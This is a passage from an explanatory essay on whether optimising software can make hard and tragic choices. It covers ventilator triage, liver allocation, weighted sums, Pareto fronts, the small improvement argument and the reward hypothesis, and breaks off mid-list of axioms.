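# Can machines make tragic and value-laden choices?

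## Optimisation and two kinds of choice that resist it

Much decision-making software works by optimisation: it scores every option and picks the one with the highest score. Philosophers have long described two kinds of choice that do not seem to fit this procedure: those where no option is best, and those where one option is clearly best but a decent person who takes it still has something to answer for. Hospitals and public agencies are now interested in handing such decisions to software, so these descriptions have become part of arguments about what software can do and what people should let it do.

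### Two cases

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) described a pupil who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he badly wanted to avenge him. His father was quarrelling with his mother and leaned towards collaboration. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her one consolation. He could leave for England and join the Free French Forces in fighting Germany, or he could stay and help his mother to live.

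He knew that if he left, and perhaps died, his mother would fall into despair. He also knew that whatever he did for her would certainly help her, while the journey to England might end in a Spanish camp or at a desk filling in forms, in which case his sacrifice would help nobody.

Sartre considered several rules that might guide the student. A Christian must love his neighbour and take the harder road, but this does not settle which neighbour to love or which road is harder. A Kantian must never treat a person merely as a means, but the student risks treating the men who fight on his behalf that way if he stays, and his mother that way if he goes. The student proposed to go by feeling, and to stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else. Sartre objected that only staying could prove he loved her that much, so the feeling could not guide his choice. Sartre therefore had only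 one reply: "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

In the other case, a doctor in an intensive care unit has one free ventilator and two patients who both want treatment and are likely to die without it. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) asked 763 members of the UK public in May and June 2020 to imagine being this doctor. In each scenario the patients differed in one respect, such as age, frailty or chance of survival. Respondents could choose a patient or toss a coin.

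British intensive care got through the first wave of Covid-19 without having to ration ventilators explicitly, but northern Italy did not. The doctors who spoke to Rosenbaum (2020) for *Facing Covid-19 in Italy* hesitated to describe how they were deciding. One gave her a hypothetical case in which a 65-year-old and an 85-year-old with other illnesses both need the only ventilator, and said "you intubate the 65-year-old". American doctors did not know that March whether they would have to make the same choices. *Toughest Triage: Allocating Ventilators in a Pandemic* (2020) compared about 169,000 ventilators with a forecast of 2.4 to 21 million hospital patients. Based on Italian experience, 10 to 25 per cent of those patients would need ventilation, which is between 1.4 and 31 patients for each machine.

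### What it means to optimise

Optimising requires a list of options and an objective function, which is a rule that gives each option a number. The rest is a mechanical process of calculating every option's number and choosing the option with the highest.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a candidate rule for donated livers that scores each patient by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. In an example with invented figures, the penalty is one point per hundred kilometres. A patient with an urgency of 30 who is 200 kilometres away scores 28, and a sicker patient with an urgency of 35 who is 900 kilometres away scores 26, so the liver goes to the nearer patient. If the penalty is halved, the scores become 29 and 30.5, and the liver goes to the sicker patient.

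Only the weight on distance changed between those two calculations, and no measurement can determine what that weight should be. Somebody has to decide how to weigh a fair chance for patients in remote places against the risks of a longer journey. A choice is value-laden when it depends on such a judgement, so that two people could agree on every fact and still rank the options differently. Allocating the ventilator is value-laden too. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that one might try to produce the most health overall, treat equal need equally, or put the worst off first, and these principles can favour different patients.

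Scalarisation combines several objectives into one number by weighting each of them. Self-driving cars rely on it. According to Wang, the standard planning software scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use, then takes the path with the best weighted total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to spread risk among people on the road.

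Ranking options by a single number also assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or both are equally good. Decision theorists call this assumption Completeness. Numbers impose it because, of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. An optimiser that compares the student's two courses can therefore return "go", "stay" or "a tie", but it cannot return "neither is better, and it is not a tie".

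Economists meet the same condition when they assign utilities. If a shopper takes three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges were just as affordable, the economist gives the chosen basket the larger number. The number records only the ranking, not any inner sensation. Such a record is possible when the shopper's preferences are complete and transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. A score is therefore no evidence that the options could be ranked, because whoever wrote the function assumed that they could.

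### Hard choices and tragic choices

Writers often call both the student's choice and the doctor's a "moral dilemma". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the usual definition: a person ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, calls the allocation of ventilators perhaps the paradigm case. But the term covers two features that can occur separately, and conflating them leads to mistakes in arguments about machines.

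In some choices, no option is best. Philosophers who follow Ruth Chang call a choice hard when neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) starts from cases where each alternative is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang's own explanation is that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. A hard choice differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option would break a tie but would not settle a hard choice.

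Hard choices can be about small things. Chang's leading example is choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and Wang's is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. A choice can also be agonising without being hard. Someone who must cut off an arm to stay alive knows which option is better, and Chang sets such cases aside.

The other feature is that every option sacrifices a moral claim that keeps its force, even if one option is clearly best. A choice with this feature is tragic. In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes two questions. The "obvious question" is what we shall do, and the "tragic question" is whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. A person can answer the first with complete confidence and still have to answer no to the second. *Professional ethics*, an article on decisions in neonatal intensive care, applies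 this distinction to cost-benefit analysis. Adding up costs and benefits picks out the option with the largest net good, but it does not identify which options involve serious wrongdoing, and it can leave the impression that the tragic question did not arise. The same is true of any procedure that returns only the top-scoring option.

A choice can be tragic without being hard. In the ventilator case, if one patient has an 80 per cent chance of survival and the other 10 per cent, few people hesitate. In three of the four comparisons of survival chances that Wilkinson and colleagues tried, including this one, between 72 and 93 per cent of respondents chose the patient with the better odds. Yet the other patient also wanted treatment, had a claim on the same doctor, and will probably die for lack of it. *Moral Dilemmas in Greek Tragedies* reports that the philosopher Christopher Gowans prefers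 the term "inescapable moral wrongdoing" for this reason, since "dilemma" suggests wavering and a good person can see exactly what to do and still be forced to do wrong.

"Wrong" may be too strong a word. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) defends the view that breaking an obligation is sometimes not wrong, and so does not prove that a dilemma is genuine. But even on that view, the person who breaks it may owe an explanation, an apology or some attempt at compensation. Owing any of these is enough to meet the definition of a tragic choice. The definition requires only a moral remainder, something still owed or rightly regretted after the best available choice, whether that remainder is a wrong or a loss.

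Not every sacrifice makes a choice tragic. Danaher gives the example of a donor who supports a de-worming charity because it does more good per dollar, while homeless people nearby go on suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people think such a donor has failed morally, so long as the money went to a worthy cause. The doctor's choice is a stronger example because the doctor already has a duty to each of the two patients.

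The student's choice would be hard without being tragic if the war were over, his mother were well and had company, and he were deciding between medicine and the theatre. He would abandon nobody whichever he chose, but he might find that neither life is better and that a slightly higher salary in one would not decide the matter.

In Sartre's original case, the student's choice seems both hard and tragic, though some philosophers doubt that it is hard. They think he is simply unsure of the consequences, and that if he knew he would make a real difference to the war, the duty to fight would prevail. His mother would be just as desolate, so the choice would be tragic without being hard. Wang replies that the student could still be at a loss even if he knew all the facts, including exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. A minority, the epistemicists, insist that even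 then a right ranking exists and he merely cannot see it. Sartre's version cannot settle the matter, because the student's journey to England is doubtful from the start.

People's behaviour doesn't settle the question either. When the two patients' chances were 51 and 49 per cent, about half of the respondents in the UK survey tossed a coin, and 65 per cent did so for patients aged 72 and 71. Some may have done so because they thought the options were equally good, others because they thought the options were not equal but neither was better, and others because they thought fairness calls for an equal chance whatever the ranking.

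### Four questions about machines

"Machines cannot make such choices" can mean at least four things, and a person can consistently accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. Can a machine output an answer?
2. Can it recognise what kind of choice it faces?
3. Can the choice be its own?
4. May people give it the authority to choose?

Nobody disputes that a machine can produce an answer to these choices. Even a coin toss can settle the student's future. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* describes two prominent American protocols, New York State's and one first proposed by White and Lo. Both use how ill a patient is on admission and what other illnesses the patient has, and neither needs AI. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can go further if asked. Wang grants that it can take the competing objectives into account, describe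 the choice as hard and still give a verdict. An argument that machines are unfit for these choices therefore can't rest on a failure to answer.

Whether machines can recognise hard or tragic choices is disputed, and the two abilities are separate because a choice can be hard, tragic, both or neither. Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot tell a hard choice from a tie or from a clear preference, and calls this the Identification Problem. Recognising a tragic choice means noticing that even the best option leaves someone's claim unmet. A list of triage scores does not show that unmet claim, because the patient who loses out appears only as a lower number.

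Wang's Resolution Problem is whether the choice can be the machine's own. People facing a hard choice can often form a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts, which is close to what Sartre meant by "invent". Wang argues that a machine can probably only do what he calls picking, which is selecting an option arbitrarily. If engineers set the weights beforehand, the machine may only be carrying out their choice.

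Being able to make a choice does not give someone the authority to make it. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* reviewed 26 sets of guidelines. Fifteen recommended that each hospital form a triage committee separate from the doctors treating the patients, to keep decisions objective, avoid conflicts of commitment and spare those doctors distress. The other eleven did not address who should decide. The treating doctors can presumably recognise a tragic choice and make it their own, but the fifteen sets would still have given the decision to a committee. Authority can also be given where that ability is absent, as when survey respondents let a coin toss settle their decision.

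These questions are easily confused in practice. *Ethics Education in COVID-19* records how medical students approached the allocation of ventilators. One response called for an automatic risk score for every patient, a committee to bear the responsibility, and someone to lift the "burden of guilt" from the treating doctor. A score would supply an answer and a committee the authority, but it is much less clear that either could relieve the guilt. The same response also called the decision impossible for an individual to make.

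## Why some options cannot be ranked

If values were like weights on a scale, hard choices would be impossible, because two weights either balance or one is heavier. The main argument that hard choices exist is based on what happens when one option improves slightly. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument succeeds, and those who accept it disagree about what it shows.

### The small improvement argument

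The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells. A person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose that a law firm offers her £70,000 a year and then adds £1,000. Call the original law career A, the clarinet career B, and the better-paid law career A+. Chang, in *Hard Choices*, sets out the argument in five steps:

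1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Step 4 follows because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. Similarly, if two people are the same height, anyone taller than one is taller than the other. A+ is better than A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B, which contradicts step 3.

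Every step has to use the same standard of comparison, which Chang calls the covering consideration. In this example, the standard is how good each career would be for this person overall, and the pay rise has to make the law career better by that standard. If she already had all the money she could use, an extra £1,000 would not make the law career any better for her, and step 2 would be false.

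Anyone who thinks the two careers must have a ranking has to reject step 1 or step 3. If one career is better, step 1 is false. If they are exactly equal, the extra £1,000 makes law better, so step 3 is false. Epistemicists say that one of the two steps is false but that we may be unable to tell which. Some philosophers of language also think one of the steps is false, because they think the logic of comparative words guarantees that, of any two things, one is at least as good as the other. Those who explain the case by vagueness don't call either step false, but they deny that both are true. Raz and Chang accept all five steps.

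### Different kinds of value

Different kinds of good, such as money and music, often have no common unit, but this does not prevent us from ranking them. The lack of a unit therefore does not by itself explain the lawyer's difficulty. Chang points out that no unit of well-being measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, yet the achievement plainly contributes more. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, makes the same point with the example of someone who loves bananas and hates apples, and who can choose the banana without first finding a unit for both.

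Chang and Sen use "incommensurable" and related terms for the lack of a common unit, whereas Wang uses "incommensurable" for options that are neither better, worse nor equal. In Wang's sense, incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the goods they contain. One shopper may find three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges equally good. Another may prefer neither basket, even after one of them is slightly improved. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both shoppers, but only the second finds the baskets incommensurable.

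Whether two options can be ranked also depends on how much of each there is. Chang finds a normal bowl of lemon sorbet neither better nor worse than a normal slice of apple pie, but a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice. Likewise, a clarinet career of constant debt and empty halls could be worse than the law job, even though music and money would still be different kinds of value.

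Regret is also a poor guide to whether options can be ranked. The philosopher James Griffin observed that people can miss what they gave up even when they clearly preferred what they took. Someone who likes vanilla best and picks two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate may still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla does not replace it.

### Ignorance and vagueness

Epistemicists hold that a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist does not know which is better. Such a person knows little about how either career would turn out, and can also misjudge how much each consideration matters. On this view, there is nothing unusual about the careers themselves, and "better" follows its ordinary logic.

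Chang's reply starts with judgements that people have authority over. Suppose you care only about which dessert tastes better to you right now. You try the sorbet and the pie and find neither tastier. You then improve the pie with whipped cream, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. More research would not help, because there is no hidden fact about which tastes better to you. If the improvement might be too slight to notice, you can add more cream and some cinnamon. Chang thinks the same can happen with a more serious choice, such as between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, when the question is which you find more painful.

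An epistemicist can answer that people judge their own tastes less well than they suppose. This answer becomes less convincing as the improvement to one option grows, but it remains possible. It is also easier to defend for careers, where a person's first impression can plainly be wrong. Chang accepts that ignorance usually accompanies a hard choice and denies only that it makes the choice hard. She adds that acting well requires practical certainty rather than knowledge. A person can be sure enough that the kitchen light is off to carry on to work, and can be sure in the same way that neither of two options is better.

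The philosopher John Broome and others think instead that "better" is vague, like "bald". "Bald" has borderline cases, and counting the hairs does not resolve them. On this view, either one career is better or the two are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) therefore objects that the five steps cannot distinguish true incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. The lawyer says that A+ is not better than B, but she may be entitled to say only that it is not clearly better.

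This explanation is economical, since everyone already accepts that ordinary words are vague. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for options that truly lack a ranking. If the law salary rises pound by pound until law is definitely better than the clarinet, there is presumably no exact pound at which "neither is better" gives way to "law is better". So at some salaries it is false that the clarinet is better and unclear whether law is. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that law is better in such a case. But then no salary would be unclear, and there would be an exact boundary, which seemed incredible. Broome therefore accepted vagueness and rejected unrankable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, reports many counterexamples to the principle and advises caution about his conclusion.

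Chang makes two objections to the vagueness view. First, a person agonising over a career is not puzzled about the meaning of a word. Second, if it were merely indeterminate what she should do, she could always resolve the difficulty by choosing arbitrarily. The second objection is weaker than it looks. Wang notes that tossing a coin seems wrong for Sartre's student but entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, although both choices have the same structure. The coin may therefore seem wrong because the decision is important, not because of how the options are related.

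### Incomparability and parity

Raz concluded from the small improvement argument that some options are incomparable. If law is neither better nor worse than music, and the two are not equally good, then there is nothing more to say about how they compare. He also thought that some relationships depend on refusing certain comparisons. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation was that being capable of companionship partly consists in regarding companionship and money as incommensurable. He did not say that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

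If two options are incomparable, it is hard to see how anyone could choose between them for a reason. Raz considered a case in which a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, but you want the pear. He argued that your desire for the pear is not one of the reasons being compared, but can still make choosing it rational. Chang replies that if the desire bears on which dessert to choose, it should have been part of the comparison from the start, and the pear might then have been the better choice. If the desire does not bear on the choice, introducing it later replaces the original question with a different one.

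Chang proposes instead that the two options are comparable but on a par. To explain this, she asks whether the difference in value between two options favours one of them and whether it has any size.

| How A relates to B | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the size of the difference above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

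A bowl of lemon sorbet does not differ from itself in tastiness. It differs greatly in tastiness from apple pie, but neither dessert is tastier than the other. Chang thinks this seems paradoxical only because people assume values behave like lengths and weights. Pleasure has a quality as well as a quantity, and she sees no reason why two things that differ in quality must be ranked as more, less or equal.

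That shows at most that parity is possible. To show that apparently incomparable things are comparable, Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She applies this to each step back up the line and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. If Mozart is neither more creative, less creative nor equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them.

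Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this reasoning depends on the vagueness of "comparable with". The reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which adding one grain never turns a few grains into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains ever could. Everyone rejects that conclusion, although nobody can say which grain makes the difference. Comparability might likewise end somewhere along the line of sculptors, even if nobody can say where. Chang anticipated this objection, but it is serious because her argument requires her principle about small changes to hold over the whole line, and the principle is most plausible for one step at a time.

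Her other argument for parity does not depend on the chain. People choose careers and homes rationally, guided by reasons, and she thinks they could not do so if the options were incomparable. The strength of this argument depends on her case against Raz.

### Several permissible rankings

On a different account, hard choices arise because reasonable people may rank the options differently. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, define value through permissible preferences, meaning those a person may fittingly have. A is better than B if every permissible ranking puts A above B, and the two are equally good if every one puts them level. If permissible rankings disagree, typically because there is more than one reasonable way to weigh the things that matter, the options are incommensurable.

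For example, suppose law scores 9 out of 10 for security and 5 for fulfilment, while the clarinet scores 3 and 9. If fulfilment counts for half of the total, law scores 7 and the clarinet 6. At 60 per cent the totals are equal, and at 70 per cent law scores 6.2 and the clarinet 7.2. If any weight on fulfilment from 50 to 70 per cent is reasonable, some permissible rankings put law first and others put the clarinet first, so neither career is better and they are not equally good.

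If the pay rise lifts law's security score to 9.2, the improved law career scores higher than the original at every permissible weight, so A+ is better than A. But the level point moves only to about 61 per cent. The clarinet still scores higher than the improved law career at the higher weights, so A+ is not better than B. Steps 1 to 3 of the small improvement argument are all true in this example, even though each weighting on its own produces a complete ranking.

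In the model, comparability also comes in degrees. If the clarinet career scored 8 for fulfilment instead of 9, the original law career would win across five-sixths of the permissible range. At 7.5, the law career would win across the whole range, so it would simply be better. Hájek and Rabinowicz call one option "almost better" than another when nearly all permissible rankings favour it. This fits the fact that some comparisons feel harder than others. They find it difficult to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, a little easier to compare Einstein with Chopin, easier still with Schumann, and easy with the mediocre composer Salieri.

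The model's numbers depend on which rankings are permissible, but it leaves open what makes a ranking permissible. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow for incomplete preferences, and suggest treating an agent who has them as undecided between several complete rankings. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has questioned this kind of approach, arguing that if Chang's argument supports a fourth relation between values, it also supports a fourth relation between preferences.

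Hájek and Rabinowicz tested their account on a puzzle about populations. The puzzle starts with a population whose members all have excellent lives, then repeatedly makes the population much larger and the lives slightly worse. Each step can look like an improvement, but the sequence ends with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. The view that this last population is better than the first is called the Repugnant Conclusion. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some of the steps lead only to a population that is almost better than the one before, and that a chain of such steps can end in a worse population. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, regard the proposal as a step forward but argue that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks.

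A defender of vagueness could use the same model by reading each permissible ranking as one way of making "better" precise. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept this and do not claim to have settled which reading is right. The two readings differ on the lawyer who weights fulfilment at 55 per cent and the clarinettist who weights it at 65. On the permissible-rankings view, both people's preferences are fitting and neither career is better. On the vagueness view, one of the three familiar relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which.

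### The money pump

A person who accepts that neither career is better, and that they are not equal, will probably have incomplete preferences, meaning that she neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them. Wang notes that some economists class this as "bounded rationality", which suggests a defect. A money-pump argument is meant to show that it is one. *Money-Pump Arguments* explains that the method is to show that an otherwise rational agent who breaks a supposed rule of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which offers were coming.

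Suppose she holds the £70,000 law offer, A. Someone offers to exchange it for the clarinet career, B. She prefers neither, so she may accept. They then offer to exchange B for A−, the same law job at £69,000. The small pay cut doesn't make her prefer B, just as a small rise didn't make her prefer law, so she may accept again. She now holds A−, which is worse than the A she started with. She might pay a fee to get A back, and the exchanges could then start again.

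Someone who was indifferent between A and B would not make the second exchange, because A− is worse than A and therefore worse than anything equal to A. The trap works only if small changes to one option do not create a preference, as in the small improvement argument.

The lawyer's incomplete preferences allow her to make each trade but do not require it. She could keep A without giving up anything she prefers to it. A person with circular preferences, who preferred B to A, A− to B and A to A−, would want to make every trade. Defenders of Completeness can answer that rational preferences should not even allow a series of choices that is certain to leave the lawyer worse off.

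The argument matters for machines because some people in AI safety claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy rules such as Completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, rest on substantive assumptions that may well be false. The exchanges above assume that the agent ignores what she has already given up when she considers each new offer. She can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has turned down. She turned down A when she took B, so she refuses A−, which is worse than A, and keeps B, which is not. She can do this without deciding whether law is better than music.

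The rule makes her choices depend on her history. If she once turned down A, she must now choose B over A−, whereas a person with identical preferences who was never offered A may choose either. That seems odd if only future results should matter. Broome defends the rule by arguing that choosing music over law is also, implicitly, choosing music over any worse career in law. She may later change her mind, provided she disowns the earlier choice. In his view, her position is puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once, and ending up worse off than she might have been is not in itself irrational.

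After an agent has followed the rule, an observer could find a complete ranking that fits her behaviour, such as one on which B was at least as good as A all along. A critic might therefore say that she has in effect acquired complete preferences. But that ranking did not guide her first choice. She could have kept A instead, and the observer would then have needed a different ranking.

### Optimal and maximal options

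Avoiding loss does not tell the lawyer what to choose initially. Sen argues that she can choose rationally even though no option is best. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is therefore maximal. If her options are A, B and A−, both A and B are maximal, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other. A−, the worse law job, is not maximal because A is better. She therefore has a reason to reject A− and may choose either A or B.

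When every pair of options has a ranking and the ranking is transitive, the two standards pick out the same options. They can pick out different ones when some pair has no ranking. In Sen's example, a man called Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, where no one would die, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After reasoning as far as he can, he may judge that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He can still judge that losing Nineveh is less bad than losing the whole of Syria. His incomplete ranking excludes many options, and he can reasonably choose either of the two that remain.

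Maximality also helps when a gap in the ranking is due to ignorance. In the old story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. One probably is better, but going to either would be better than starving. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) uses the term "inescapability" for the fact that people, like the doctor with one ventilator, may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging.

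Chang thinks that "not worse" does not always justify a choice. If two options are on a par, they have been compared and neither was found worse. If they are incomparable, "not worse" means only that the comparison failed. Sen would reply that the comparison need not have failed. For Ashraf, it is false that saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand people, and the reverse is also false. Together, these two definite answers form a complete judgement that the options have no ranking.

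Even so, maximality can permit a loss when choices come in sequence. If B and A− are the only options available, both are maximal, so an agent that has already traded A for B may then trade B for A−, as in the money pump. The rule against taking anything worse than a rejected option prevents this because A− is still compared with A after A is no longer available.

The philosopher Caspar Hare describes a further difficulty that arises with risk. Suppose a coin toss will decide the lawyer's career and she can choose between two bets. The first gives her law with a £1,000 bonus on heads and the clarinet with a £1,000 bonus on tails. The second gives her the clarinet on heads and law on tails, with no bonus. The first bet looks better because it offers the same even chance of each career, plus £1,000 whatever happens. Yet on heads, law with the bonus is not better than the clarinet, and on tails,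 the clarinet with the bonus is not better than law. Hare argues that she should take the bet with the bonus. An agent that compared the bets only one result at a time would find both maximal and might choose the one without the bonus.

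## What optimising systems do with a hard choice

An optimiser that scores the two options facing Sartre's student can return one of them or a tie. Some systems avoid the single score and return a list of options. As engineers ordinarily use them, neither method can mark a choice as hard. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this limit applies to all machines or only to these designs.

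### Weighted sums

Suppose option A scores 8 on one objective and 3 on another, while option B scores 4 and 6. They could be two careers marked for security and fulfilment, or two taxi routes marked for speed and comfort. Scalarisation usually means taking a weighted sum. If the first objective has weight w and the second has the remainder, 1 − w, the totals are:

- A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
- B: 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w

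At a weight of 0.4, A scores 5.0 and B scores 5.2, so B wins. At 0.5, A wins by 5.5 to 5.0. The winner changes at a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43, where both options score 5.14.

That is an exact tie, not a hard choice. If A's first score rises from 8 to 8.2, its total at the same weight becomes 5.23 and A wins. In a hard choice, such a small improvement would not decide between the options. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 24 for both options, but the improved A still wins with 24.6. Any formula that produces one number and rewards improvements will behave the same way.

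Weighted sums can also miss compromises. An option C that scores 5.5 and 4.5 on the two objectives loses to A or B at every possible weight, even though neither beats it on both. Someone looking for a compromise might want to know that C exists.

### Pareto fronts

Pareto optimisation finds C without weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. If a fourth option, D, scores 3 and 5, B dominates it and the front contains A, B and C. In Sen's terms, these three are maximal if we accept only rankings on which both objectives agree.

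The front contains no further information about how the three compare. If A's first score were 8,000, B would still be on the front because it is better on the second objective. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The choice is easy, but both options are on the front because only the second includes cake.

The front also looks the same whether two options are equally good or incommensurable. One of the two shoppers with baskets of apples and oranges was indifferent between the baskets, and the other could not rank them. Both baskets are on the front for each shopper. Two options on a front may therefore present an easy choice, a tie or a hard choice.

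Wang accepts that engineers mainly use Pareto fronts to discard bad options, and that the method does this well. He objects that none of the usual later steps draws the missing distinction. Using a weighted sum to choose from the front restores the assumption that every pair of options can be ranked.

### Choosing a rule for donated livers

The rule for donated livers that Wang describes comes from a study by Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues. They tested it by simulating the American system with records of patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011. They ran each policy 20 times and averaged the results, as they explain in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, the companion website to their 2020 paper.

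They compared seven schemes. One grouped the country's 58 local donation areas into larger districts, and four drew circles around the donor hospital. The remaining two scored patients continuously, to avoid sudden changes in priority at a boundary. In these two schemes, patients in the most urgent category within 600 nautical miles came first, starting with the nearest. Every other patient in the country received a score:

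score = urgency − λ × distance

The parameter λ sets how heavily distance counts. If λ is zero, livers go to the sickest patients wherever they are. One of the two schemes rounded distances to the nearest 50 nautical miles, so that trivial differences in location would not usually decide who received a liver. Rounding creates more ties, which the scheme breaks by time on the waiting list, but it doesn't identify hard choices.

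For each policy, the researchers recorded deaths, transport distance and time, the share of organs flown, and how much patients' typical urgency at transplant varied between areas. Large variation means that patients in some areas must become much sicker than patients elsewhere before they get a liver. Wang reports that the resulting trade-off curves showed which policies were dominated and which lay on the front, where improving one outcome meant worsening another. The researchers left policymakers to choose among the policies on the front.

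The algorithm never has to make a hard choice when a liver arrives, because someone has already fixed λ. The curve shows policymakers how much deaths or transport would increase for a given gain in geographical fairness, but not how large an increase they should accept.

Bertsimas and colleagues also used machine learning to estimate which patients would die or have to leave the waiting list within three months. When they replaced the standard urgency score with this estimate under the existing policy of 11 districts, there were an average of 418 fewer deaths a year in their simulations. Accurate predictions can improve the available policies, but people still have to choose between those on the front.

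American organ policy has since moved further towards weighted sums. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2023) reports that UNOS, the organisation that manages the transplant system, decided in 2018 to redesign its rules around points for several criteria. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022) describes the resulting composite score for livers as a weighted sum used to rank candidates. Volunteers from the clinical and patient communities help develop these policies.

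Software has made policymakers' options much easier to explore. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a new program that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. Researchers could therefore test thousands of policies, and committee members could examine the results on an interactive website. But as Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ethics-by-design*, policymakers still have to reconcile the differing value judgements of the people affected.

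### Goodman's hard limit

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues that even a sufficiently advanced AI system could not do the committee's job as well. He accepts Chang's account of parity and notes that every application of machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces the good and bad aspects of a result to one number. Scoring options this way assumes Completeness, so it cannot represent two options as on a par. Goodman concludes that AI can't resolve hard choices, and that this limit is philosophical rather than technical.

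To make AI safer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines learn human values from what people choose. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, the standard model of rational choice implies that she finds the pie at least as tasty. If she also prefers pie with cream to plain pie, the model predicts that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet. But if pie and sorbet are on a par for her, she may reasonably choose the sorbet next time, even if the pie comes with cream. Goodman therefore denies that people have anything like a reward function for a machine to discover.

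He also argues that hard choices arise in the design of AI itself. Researchers have published more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, and some of them conflict. Suppose 50 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men applying for a job would be good at it, and a hiring algorithm is given only each applicant's sex. If it gives every woman a score of 50 and every man 30, the scores are accurate for each group. But a man who would be good at the job scores 20 points less than an equally good woman. Giving everyone 40 removes that gap but makes the scores wrong for both groups.

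The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that fairness demands of this kind are generally incompatible. Goodman infers that some definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one of them. But incompatibility means only that no algorithm can satisfy every definition, so the definitions lie on a Pareto front. One could still be better than the others for a particular purpose.

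The argument from objective functions to AI in general also has a gap. In machine learning, the objective function often scores how well the system performs, not the options it compares. Someone could train a program to sort pairs of options into "first better", "second better", "equal" and "hard", and score it on the proportion it labels correctly. That score is a single number, but the program can still label a pair "hard". Goodman's argument is stronger against systems whose objective function scores the options themselves, such as the liver rule or the planning software in a self-driving car.

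### What a single reward can represent

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that maximising expected total reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Goodman rejects the hypothesis for hard choices. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what the hypothesis requires.

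They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible sequences of events, including gambles between sequences. They prove that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first two are Completeness and transitivity, the conditions that economists rely on when they assign utilities. The other three are:

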